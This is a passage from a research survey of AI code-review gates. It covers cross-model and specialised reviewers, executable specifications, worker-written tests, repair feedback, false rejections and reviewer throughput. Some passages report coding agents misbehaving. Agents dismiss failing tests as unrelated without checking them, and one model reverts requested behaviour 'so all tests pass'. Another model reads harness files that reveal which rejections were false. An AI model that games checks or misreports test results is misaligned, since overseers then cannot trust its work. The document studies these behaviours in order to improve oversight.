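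Only ten of the 30 pieces were code. On those, Claude's fresh reviews had the highest F1, at 40.7, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4 when it saw the original request and 29.8 when it didn't. The outside models' advantage was clearest in the tutorials, where all six kinds of outside review beat all four kinds of review by Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the outside models, scored below Claude's fresh reviews overall, so using a different model doesn't automatically improve the review.

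The outside reviewers introduced some errors of their own. In 136 of their 1,995 false alarms, a model apparently flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because its training data didn't include it. A worker that acted on such a finding would remove working code.

Several problems limit how far Song's percentages can be relied on. One person did the study. According to the run logs, Claude itself planted the errors, working from the correct version each time. Errors made on purpose may be quite unlike the accidental worker errors that a gate has to catch. Song also discarded a run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. The remaining Claude reviews also lack raw output.

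The scoring may have favoured the outside model. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first round were in English. Song reports these problems, and they are serious enough that the 14-point difference needs independent replication.

BOBA-Bench is better evidence on this point because its errors were real and every model reviewed every other model's code. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient with its own wrong code than with other models', as we would expect if reviewer and worker shared blind spots. The results for the other models were mixed.

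### Is a reviewer from the same family worse?

Zhang and colleagues used one reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, for all seven workers. Two of the workers, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, are from the same model family as the reviewer. (Four of the six authors work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen.) If shared training made a reviewer much less useful, those two should have gained least from review. The table shows the average published change, in percentage points, across the eight self-check designs and across the four review designs.

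| Worker | Terminal-Bench, self-check | Terminal-Bench, reviewer | SWE-bench Verified, self-check | SWE-bench Verified, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +9.1 | +14.9 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +9.8 | +10.4 | +0.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +8.5 | +9.2 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −0.3 | +3.0 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −3.3 | +4.2 | −1.3 | +17.0 |
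| MiniMax-M2.5 | +2.1 | +7.9 | +8.9 | +9.2 |

On Terminal-Bench, the Qwen workers gained the most from the Qwen reviewer, an average of 12.6 points compared with 5.7 for the other five workers. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen workers gained an average of 2.6 points and the others gained 6.5. Much of that gap comes from Kimi-K2.7-Code. Excluding it, the others gained an average of 3.9 points.

Neither result is much evidence about family by itself. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen workers improved under all 17 designs, including plain instructions and self-checks that involved no reviewer. They may have had more errors that any second look would fix, or their unchecked runs may have scored low by chance. Subtracting the self-check column from the reviewer column removes most of this problem, because both columns use nearly the same unchecked runs as their baseline. By this measure, the reviewer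 added 3.2 points beyond a self-check for the Qwen workers and 4.3 for the others on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it added 2.6 and 2.9.

Those differences are far too small to show a penalty for pairing a worker with a reviewer from the same model family, but they don't rule one out either. There are only two Qwen workers, and the individual figures vary a lot. More importantly, no reviewer from another family examined the same work. If Qwen3.7-Plus were a particularly good reviewer overall but somewhat worse at reviewing Qwen's code, this table would look much the same. A proper test would give each worker's submissions to reviewers from several families, as BOBA-Bench did, let the worker revise them, and then grade the revisions.

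For a team choosing a reviewer today, the reviewer's skill seems to matter more than which company made it. The damage in the contest experiment came from an outside reviewer that was weaker at programming than the writer, while the Qwen workers did well with a cheaper model from the same family that could run the code.

### Are several specialised reviewers better than one?

Agents that use the same model can also look for different errors if they divide the work. One agent looks for security problems, another checks performance and so on, as in Cloudflare's gate. Li and colleagues compared two such teams with single agents that had the same overall job. All of them used GPT-4o-mini on 328 proposed changes to Java programs.

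The larger team, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of quality, and a step that merges their comments. The single agent it was compared with received all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. In the second comparison, the agents could also use established tools for tasks such as predicting defects and checking style. Each team member had one tool, while the single agent had them all.

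Language models then judged the review comments. A comment counted as accurate if it identified problems correctly without adding errors or irrelevant material.

| Reviewer | Accurate | Partly accurate | Asked for a code change | Tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 agents | 48.6% | 21.0% | 89.3% | 47,222 |
| One agent, merged instructions | 55.8% | 15.4% | 94.7% | 1,610 |
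| Team with one specialist tool each | 74.9% | 11.0% | 79.6% | 35,031 |
| One agent with all the tools | 63.6% | 25.7% | 97.8% | 3,667 |

Hydra Reviewer used 29 times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse on every measure except the share of partly accurate comments. When the agents had tools, the team produced more fully accurate comments than the single agent, but a fifth of the team's comments asked for no change, and the single agent was slightly ahead if partly accurate comments also count.

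Li and colleagues also passed the comments to another system that revised the code. Code revised using Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems than code revised using the single agent's comments in 15 of the 18 aspects of quality. In the aspect closest to ordinary bugs, whether the code does what it should, the judges counted an average of 1.64 problems per change with Hydra Reviewer and 0.94 with the single agent. For the agents with tools, the team and the single agent led to similar results.

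One possible reason is that an agent told to find performance problems will usually report one, much as the models Jin and Chen tested became stricter when asked for explanations and fixes. Eighteen such agents would then produce many doubtful findings for the merging step to sort out. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Separate prompts can direct a model's attention but can't supply knowledge it lacks.

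The experiment measured the quality of comments and revisions, not how many bugs the reviewers missed. A team could catch an extra serious bug and still lose on average because its other comments were wordy or wrong. The judges' problem counts also correlated only moderately (0.40 to 0.68) with those of two experienced developers. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small by current standards.

The extra reviewers that Zhang and colleagues tried each examined the whole change and did improve the result somewhat. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to split a review into 18 narrow jobs when the same money could pay for a second full review.

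## What do tests, specifications and specific feedback add?

A reviewer can recognise wrong code only if it knows or can work out what the code should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that AI reviewers often have no way to know this. A reviewer that sees only the code has to infer the intended behaviour from it, which Zietsman calls checking "code against code, not code against intent". It may notice that a loop stops one step early, because almost nobody wants that. But if a well-written function applies the wrong tax rule, nothing in the function shows that the rule is wrong.

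A reviewer model from another company may have learned rules that the worker's model hasn't, but it still has no record of what the customer wanted. Zietsman recommends an executable specification, which is a set of scenarios that people write before the code exists and that a program can run. For a function that splits a list into pages numbered from 0, one scenario could require page 1 to contain items 6 to 10 when there are 10 items and 5 per page. The function fails the scenario if it returns anything else.

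### Bugs that depend on an unwritten rule

Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. Separately, a program ran scenarios prepared in advance.

The first five bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year function that applied the wrong rule to century years. Claude, the only reviewer, found all five every time. The missing specification made no difference here, because any experienced programmer would recognise these as bugs.

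In the second experiment, the functions broke professional conventions. Claude found three of the five bugs in every review, and a fourth, about the size of a start-up's option pool, in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, in a function that estimated an interest rate by drawing a straight line between two known points. The bond-market convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In all five reviews, Claude instead questioned whether the input was sorted, and declared the function correct.

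The third experiment used less familiar rules and four reviewers. The table shows how many of each model's five reviews found the bug.

| Rule that the function broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" begins in the energy trade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
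| Check digit in a ship's registration number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The medical rule is that a code for an external cause cannot be the principal diagnosis, and all 20 reviews missed the violation. The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for the two kinds of aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as the official ones in all five reviews. Gemini found the swap every time, so a different model can help if it happens to have learned the rule.

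The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments. But whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, which Zietsman acknowledges gave the scenarios an unfair advantage. A team writing scenarios for a real function doesn't know which rule the worker will break, and will catch the error only if its scenarios cover that rule. The experiments therefore show that the right scenario catches a bug, but not how often a team would write it.

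The reviewers were also at a disadvantage because they had to know the rule already, whereas the scenarios stated it. In the first run of the second experiment, the descriptions inside the functions accidentally stated the conventions. Zietsman realised that Claude was comparing the code with these descriptions, and replaced them with neutral ones. Stating a convention in plain English may therefore give a reviewer much of what it needs, even without an executable test.

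Most review gates give the reviewer some plain English as well as code. In the date task, the reviewer read the request and noticed that it didn't require any particular order. The circularity argument applies fully to a reviewer that receives only code, and more narrowly to one that also receives the task. A reviewer with the task still can't check the code against a rule that the task omits and neither model knows, even with a fresh context or a more suspicious prompt.

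Running scenarios also takes no judgement. Jin and Chen gave their models a written requirement for every program, and the models still rejected a lot of correct code. A scenario produces the same result each time, though that result can be wrong, because a program can pass every scenario and still not do what its users need. Zietsman also lists faults that scenarios handle badly, such as errors that depend on timing and changes that work but undermine the design of the whole system. Zietsman sees catching the design faults as the proper job of an AI reviewer.

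### Why the worker's own tests are weak evidence

Having a model write the scenarios can save time. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model turned feature requests into scenarios in under five minutes. But if nobody checks those scenarios, the reference comes from the same kind of model as the code.

Relying on tests that the worker writes or chooses itself is weaker still. In BOBA-Bench, submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. *FeatureArc* (2026), which introduces a benchmark where ten agents extend a feature in several stages, reports a similar pattern. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

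Unfair hidden tests could produce the same pattern. To check for this, *FeatureArc* had its first author examine 60 stages in which the agent's tests had covered every listed criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated or implied the behaviour that the hidden tests required in 46 stages, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14. The agents had written tests for the right features but with the wrong expected results.

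These figures show that a worker's report that its tests pass gives a reviewer or harness very little information. Testing is still useful, because workers fix much of what their tests expose before they submit.

A test can also be too weak to catch an error. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes email. To measure the test's quality, the benchmark replaced the function with one that does nothing and returns 0. The test used a case where all the messages had already been seen, so the correct result was also 0, and the test passed on the replacement.

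In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote their own versions of existing utilities, including the build tool make. Their version of make passed all the tests they had written, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Using it to build real software exposed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug. The agents had derived both the code and the tests from the same specification, so anything they overlooked in it was probably missing from both.

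*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three agents with human developers on 240 projects. On average, the agents' test suites scored higher on traditional measures, mostly because they contained more tests. However, the agents often took the expected results from the existing code. Such a test can detect when a later change alters the behaviour, but not whether the behaviour was wrong to begin with, which is what a review gate is meant to catch.

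### Do models write tests with the same blind spots?

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how well model-written tests detect incorrect code. They used 1,840 programming-contest problems, each with about 37 incorrect submissions from the contest sites' users. Three open models wrote 50 tests for each problem, and many of the tests were invalid. The test suites often detected fewer than 60% of the incorrect submissions, and they detected every incorrect submission on fewer than 10% of the problems.

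Ma and colleagues also compared the kinds of errors that people and models make, and found that the models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were spread out. Zietsman treats this as confirmation that the worker and its tests share blind spots, but the result is partly evidence against this, because model-written tests missed human bugs more often than model bugs. That is encouraging for a gate whose worker is a model. The models' solutions also passed model-written tests much more easily than the contests' official tests. This is better evidence for shared blind spots, though it could also happen simply because the models' tests were easier. The models are old, and contest problems differ from changes to a repository, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

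The paper also explains why adding more tests of the same kind stops helping. Suppose each test has a probability p of exposing a given bug, and the tests' results have an average correlation ρ (zero if they are unrelated, one if they always agree). Ma and colleagues estimate that n tests are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so the chance of finding the bug levels off at about

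1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

If each test has a 20% chance of finding a bug (p = 0.2) and the correlation between tests is 0.1 (ρ = 0.1), an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to ten independent ones and finds the bug about 89% of the time. If ρ is 0.2, the limit falls to 67%. The formula is an approximation, but detection rates in the experiments also leveled off below 100%.

A single agent that writes both code and tests can adjust either to fit the other. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that generates and revises the two together. Most of its failures came from missing tests, where the program passed the generated tests but failed the hidden ones. In less than 10% of failures, the system changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded a valid test to keep wrong code.

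Tests that the worker didn't write seem to help more. Cuadron and Gupta ran one experiment twice, once with the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository and once without them. The tests for the new request stayed hidden both times. For the two models with clean runs in both conditions, having the earlier tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points. Success was already around 93 to 95% without them, so the gain eliminated a large share of the remaining failures. The earlier tests may have helped by showing the workers when they had broken something, but they also revealed names and conventions that the hidden tests relied on.

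### When the worker ignores a failing test

Sometimes the worker's tests expose the error and the worker submits anyway. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 wrong submissions. In at least 43, a test that later failed in the hidden grading had appeared in the worker's own output and was still failing when the worker last mentioned it. In *FeatureArc*, agents finished 367 stages with a failing test and dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of them. They had confirmed this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

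A harness could prevent some of this without a second agent by running the tests itself and refusing any change that makes a passing test fail. Requiring every test to pass would be a mistake, as a case from BOBA-Bench shows. Claude Fable 5 was working on a library that converts data into text. An earlier requested change had removed a colon from the output format, but the repository still contained two old tests that expected it. On a later request, Fable 5 saw these tests fail and correctly found that they had been failing before it started. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass", which broke the behaviour that two earlier requests had asked for.

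The tests in that repository were out of date because the benchmark hid the developers' updated versions. Real teams can keep their tests current, but someone has to update them, because an executable check is a good reference only while it matches what people want the code to do.

### What does a worker do with "verification failed"?

Cuadron and Gupta measured the repair rate by using the hidden tests as a perfect reviewer. When a submission failed, the harness sent the worker a message that external verification had failed and the repository didn't satisfy the specification, with an instruction to fix this without touching any test files. The message gave no details. It resembles the false "not complete" message in Zhang and colleagues' self-checks, except that Cuadron and Gupta's workers received it only when their code was wrong.

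Five models received the message in the conversation where they had written the code. In one round they repaired 29 to 45% of their wrong submissions, depending on the model. In one variant, the models received the bare message again after every failed repair, and in another they received a single message that also listed the names of the failing tests. Cuadron and Gupta later ran similar variants in which each repair started in a new conversation. The table shows the share of failures that workers repaired.

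| Feedback | GPT-5.6, same conversation | Kimi K3, same conversation | Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | GPT-6.1, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bare message | 30.0% | 29.5% | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Up to four bare messages | 47.6% | 52.6% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Up to eight bare messages | 53.9% | 58.7% | not tested | not tested |
| One message naming the failing tests | 46.4% | 46.8% | 44.5% | 37.1% |

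In the same conversation, naming the tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of bare messages. In a new conversation, it achieved more than four rounds did. With repeated bare messages, GPT-5.6 made a median of 16.5 model calls on errors it eventually repaired and 78 on errors it never repaired.

The useful comparison is within each column of the table. The left and right halves aren't directly comparable because they involve different models, and the right half also counts old failures that the worker had already failed to repair, which are presumably harder. For most of the other models, the new-conversation experiment was still unfinished when the paper appeared.

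The case of the three decorators, where GPT-5.6 made a new feature work but broke an older one, shows why it helps to name the failing tests. The bare message incorrectly said that the code didn't satisfy the latest request, so a worker that believed it would have looked in the wrong place. The names of the two failing tests, which mention the argument and option decorators, would have pointed the worker to the older feature.

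This is more direct evidence for the earlier explanation that Zhang and colleagues' reviewers helped mainly through their findings. The comparison is not exact, because a reviewer's finding can be wrong, unlike a report of which test failed.

The formula for a single review shows how much specific feedback helps. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 submissions are wrong. With GPT-5.6's repair rates, a perfect reviewer that only reported failure would leave 210 wrong, while a perfect reviewer that named the failing tests would leave 161. A reviewer that caught only 60% of the errors, but described each as usefully as a failing test does, would leave 216, nearly as few as the perfect reviewer that only reported failure.

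### What repairs are worth over a whole project

An uncaught error in BOBA-Bench does further damage because the next request builds on it. The five models failed the next request's own tests 23 to 31% of the time after an error that the worker hadn't repaired, and 3 to 12% of the time after a repair. Some of this difference arises because the errors that workers repair come from easier parts of a project. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same next requests starting from the developers' correct code. The models failed 6 to 14% of the time when they started from the correct code, and 22 to 29% of the time when they started from code with uncorrected errors. The broken code itself therefore probably caused a good part of the extra failures, though for one of the three models the difference could have been chance.

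Workers rarely discover such errors later on their own. In *FeatureArc*, agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. In BOBA-Bench, starting a new conversation without any message didn't help either.

Cuadron and Gupta then used the perfect check throughout chains of 20 requests. When the conversation continued from one request to the next, the check raised the share of chains with no failed requests by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6, the share rose from 44% to 59%.

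In the benchmark's standard set-up, where each request and each repair starts in a new conversation, the check was less dependable. Across ten models, the average share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained 22 points, while GPT-5.6 gained 1. The reported repair rate was 28 to 60%, up from 8 to 30% without a message, but it counts individual tests that had just started failing, so it can't be compared with the share of wrong submissions that workers repaired in the other experiments.

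With repairs, the share of chains in which the worker broke a passing test at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although for six of the ten models the increase could have been chance. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to workers having to rediscover the code in each new conversation. Naming the failing tests doesn't prevent this breakage and may make it worse. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, about 12% of repair rounds with named tests broke something, compared with 5 to 7% of rounds with the bare message, because the workers changed more code.

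The repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain. A typical chain without them took 182 to 739 calls, depending on the model.

### What if the rejection is wrong?

The random false alarms that Cuadron and Gupta sent to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also show how much harm wrong rejections do over a whole chain. Each model worked through 100 chains at each false-rejection rate, with the conversation continuing throughout. The harness still caught every wrong submission. The table shows how many of the 100 chains each model completed.

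| Correct submissions that the harness rejected | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No outside check at all | 44 | 49 |
| 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 10% | 58 | 64 |
| 20% | 54 | 58 |
| 30% | 46 | 61 |
| 40% | 49 | 53 |
| 50% | 47 | 53 |

Rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the number of successful chains by at most two. Rejecting half of them removed most of the check's benefit, but neither model did worse than without a check. A needless repair rarely broke anything, but the damage added up over 20 requests. At the 50% rejection rate, these repairs used about a third of all model calls.

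These results are better than a team could expect from an AI reviewer, because the reviewers in BOBA-Bench also accepted a lot of wrong code. The experiment varied only the false rejections, so its figures apply to a check that rarely accepts wrong code but sometimes rejects correct code, such as a good test suite with a few tests that fail at random.

False rejections did more harm when repairs started in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67 of 100 chains when half its correct submissions were rejected, compared with 69 without any check and 76 with a perfect one. With those rejections, it broke a passing test in 44 chains, compared with 20 without a check. GPT-5.6 completed 41 chains when only a tenth of its correct submissions were rejected and 49 without a check, though that difference could be due to chance. A gate should therefore probably send its objections to the conversation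 in which the worker wrote the code.

An accident in the first run of the false-rejection experiment suggests how a worker might resist a false alarm. The harness had left files in a directory the workers could read, and these files showed which rejections were false. GPT-5.6 read at least one of them in 13–19% of attempts. In that run, it resubmitted its code unchanged after 11.3% of false alarms. This fell to 1.4% once Cuadron and Gupta hid the files, and it was similarly rare in first-run attempts where GPT-5.6 hadn't opened them. The model was apparently willing to leave correct code alone if it had evidence that the objection was false. A reviewer can't provide files like these, but it can attach the exact command and output behind each objection so that the worker can check the claim before changing anything.

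## What does a review gate do to throughput?

Every rejection sends a change back to the worker, and the reviewer may then have to review the new version as well. This hardly matters with one worker and one reviewer, but in a system with hundreds of workers, the gate can determine how much work gets finished.

Suppose 200 workers each finish a change every 20 minutes, so 600 changes arrive at the gate every hour. A reviewer that needs three minutes per change can handle 20 an hour, so the system needs at least 30 reviewers. If reviewers reject 30% of submissions and every rejected change is resubmitted, the average change goes through 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 reviews. That makes 857 reviews an hour, which takes 43 reviewers.

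The figure of 43 assumes that revisions take none of the workers' time. If each revision takes a worker five minutes, the workers submit only about 542 new changes an hour, and 39 reviewers can handle them. In Zhang and colleagues' standard design, the harness accepts the revised version without a second review, so 30 reviewers would be enough at any rejection rate.

False rejections also take up reviewing time. The fairly good reviewer in the earlier example rejected 320 of 1,000 submissions, and 140 of those 320 were correct. About 44% of the second reviews would therefore go to code that was right the first time.

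### Why a queue forms before the gate is full

Thirty reviewers can get through 600 changes an hour only if none of them is ever idle, but changes arrive irregularly. A reviewer may have nothing to do for ten minutes and then receive four changes at once, none of which it could have started earlier. So a queue forms even when the reviewers could easily handle the average rate of arrivals.

The simplest queue formula assumes one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution). The average time a change spends at the gate, including the review itself, is then

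1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both measured per hour. For a reviewer that can handle 20 changes an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time at the gate | Average number of changes at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours | 39 |

In every row, the review takes three minutes on average, and the rest of the time is waiting. When arrivals rise from 16 to 19 an hour, a 19% increase, the time at the gate quadruples. At 20 arrivals or more, the queue keeps growing.

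Delays would be shorter if review times varied less. With 19 arrivals an hour, if every review took exactly three minutes, a change would spend an average of about 32 minutes waiting and being reviewed, instead of an hour. AI review times will probably vary, since a reviewer might approve a corrected typo in seconds and then spend many minutes running tests on a large change.

Rejections can bring a gate with spare capacity close to its limit. If 12 new changes arrive each hour and none are rejected, each spends an average of 7.5 minutes at the gate. If the reviewer rejects 30% of submissions, there are about 17 reviews to do each hour, and each change spends an average of 30 minutes at the gate in total, excluding revision time.

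### Delay, throughput and money

Throughput is the number of changes the system completes per hour, and delay is how long each change takes. A gate can add an hour to every change without lowering throughput if the reviewers keep up and the workers start another task while they wait. If a worker instead sits idle until it gets a verdict, a change that takes 20 minutes of work and 15 minutes of waiting occupies it for 35 minutes, and its throughput falls by 43%.

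Starting another task while a change is at the gate can also cause problems. By Little's law, the average number of changes at the gate equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. With 600 arrivals an hour and 15 minutes at the gate, an average of 150 changes are waiting or under review. The main copy of the code keeps changing in the meantime, so some of the waiting changes will conflict with work that others have merged. The worker may also have to revise its code in a new conversation, and workers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments were more likely to break things when they did so.

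When the reviewers can't keep up, adding workers doesn't increase throughput. Ten reviewers can do 200 reviews an hour, so at a 30% rejection rate the system completes 140 changes an hour whether it has 100 workers or 1,000.

Extra reviewers working in parallel relieve both problems. At 19 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time per change from an hour to under four minutes. Even if arrivals also doubled, the average would be 31 minutes with two reviewers sharing one queue, because neither would sit idle while changes were waiting.

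The cost of adding reviewers depends on whether they are AI or human. An AI reviewer uses no tokens while idle, so dividing the same changes among more AI reviewers adds little to the token bill, though each one may need its own machine to run the code. The bill grows when the extra reviewers allow the team to review more changes per hour. At Cloudflare's reported average of $1.19 per review, 857 reviews an hour would cost about $1,020. Human reviewers are paid even when the queue is empty, and a company can't hire thirty of them for one busy afternoon.

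Reviewers can examine separate changes at the same time, but merging is harder to divide up because changes that work individually may fail when combined. Somebody has to combine them and test the result.

### Hundreds of workers and one integrator

Cursor, which makes the harness of the same name, ran into this problem in early 2026 when it used agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents that wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week.

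An early version of Cursor's system had a bottleneck unrelated to review. The agents coordinated through a shared file that only one agent could lock at a time. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, and workers each completed one task without communicating with the others.

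Cursor also added an integrator agent to check quality and resolve conflicts between the workers' changes. All work had to pass through it. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin calls it an obvious bottleneck, with hundreds of workers behind one gate. Cursor tried different prompts, then removed the integrator and left the workers to resolve conflicts themselves.

This is unsurprising because the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour without the integrator, and a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each one. At three minutes per review, that rate would need at least 50 reviewers, and Lin doesn't describe trying more than one. The integrator also handled both quality checks, which many reviewers could have shared, and merging, which is harder to share. Its removal is good evidence against sending everything through one agent, but weak evidence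 against review gates in general.

Cursor made a second change, which concerned correctness more than reviewing speed. At one point, it required the code to be fully correct before every commit. A single typo or changed interface could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many of them got in each other's way trying to fix the same one.

More reviewers would not have solved this, because workers' commits were held up by errors in other workers' code, not by waiting for review. The narrower rule from the previous section rejects only changes that make a passing test fail. It might have prevented much of the pile-up by letting workers commit despite somebody else's error, but Lin doesn't report trying it.

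Lin gives no commit rate for the period when the rule applied, so it is hard to tell how much speed Cursor gained by dropping it. Other changes also affected throughput. Hundreds of agents compiling the browser at once overloaded the machine's disk. A later run split the project into many self-contained packages. Its agents spent far less time waiting for compilation, and throughput was several times higher.

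Commit counts can also overstate finished work. If one worker commits a mistake and another repairs it, that counts as two commits where a gated system might have made one. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figures for it and doesn't say how often the browser compiled. Lin also describes one run in which the code was badly broken and took a few days to work again, and recommends a separate, clean release branch that an agent regularly repairs.

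All of this comes from Cursor, which built the system and did not run gated and ungated versions side by side. The account helps explain how a gate can fail at scale, but we can't tell from it whether the ungated system produced more working software for the same money. Whether a team should tolerate errors for the sake of speed is a separate question.

Some of the review was also left for later. In another experiment, agents spent three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding about 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Lin notes that it still needed careful review. Reading the added lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take a person more than nine days.

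### How one company kept up

Most companies still have people review code after the agents finish, and people are much slower than an AI reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use AI coding tools without spending limits.

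By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Only part of this increase can be attributed to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This figure is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

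The reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of developers who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
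| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

The effect on delay is clearest among the slowest changes. As volume grew in 2025, the threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours from first commit to merge, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved because fewer pull requests received such comments.

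Human reviewing capacity did not put a hard limit on throughput here because the company let changes bypass human review. The number of merged pull requests went up partly because merging one required less human attention, so the doubling is hard to interpret as a success for AI review.

The quality measures available to He and colleagues showed no sudden decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by about the same amount. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the human reviews that disappeared may have caught little, or any extra bugs may not have been found yet. The study can't separate these explanations, and its measures would miss code that works but is harder to maintain.

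Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjustment for size. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The company did not assign the label at random, so the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the adjustment missed.

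By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests sooner than people's in every quarter it examined, though the differences were negligible. The agents' changes were also shorter.

Sometimes a change is fast because nobody reviews it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), pull requests that developers wrote with AI closed sooner than others, and most closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or related software. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a small number of very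 active people caused it. Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable, so their habits explain part of the difference.

### Longer reviews and no more finished features

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, studied more than 700 firms using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they identified when each firm began using AI and compared the changes that followed across firms that adopted it at different times. They treated assistants, which help people complete their own code, separately from agents, which write and submit code themselves.

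After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that it went from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The number of completed tasks and larger features in the firms' planning software did not change significantly.

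By Little's law, 23% more pull requests that each take 49% longer would mean about 83% more of them open at any time. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%, so each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests to handle. In the one-reviewer example, an 8% increase in arrivals, from 16 to 17.3 an hour, would lengthen the average time by almost exactly 49%. The match is a coincidence, since real reviewers don't follow such a simple formula, but the example shows that a small rise in volume can slow a busy gate a lot.

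Some of the additional time must have gone to revisions rather than waiting, because the share of pull requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled and comments per pull request rose by 35%. If the agents' code had more errors, the slower gate may have been working as intended.

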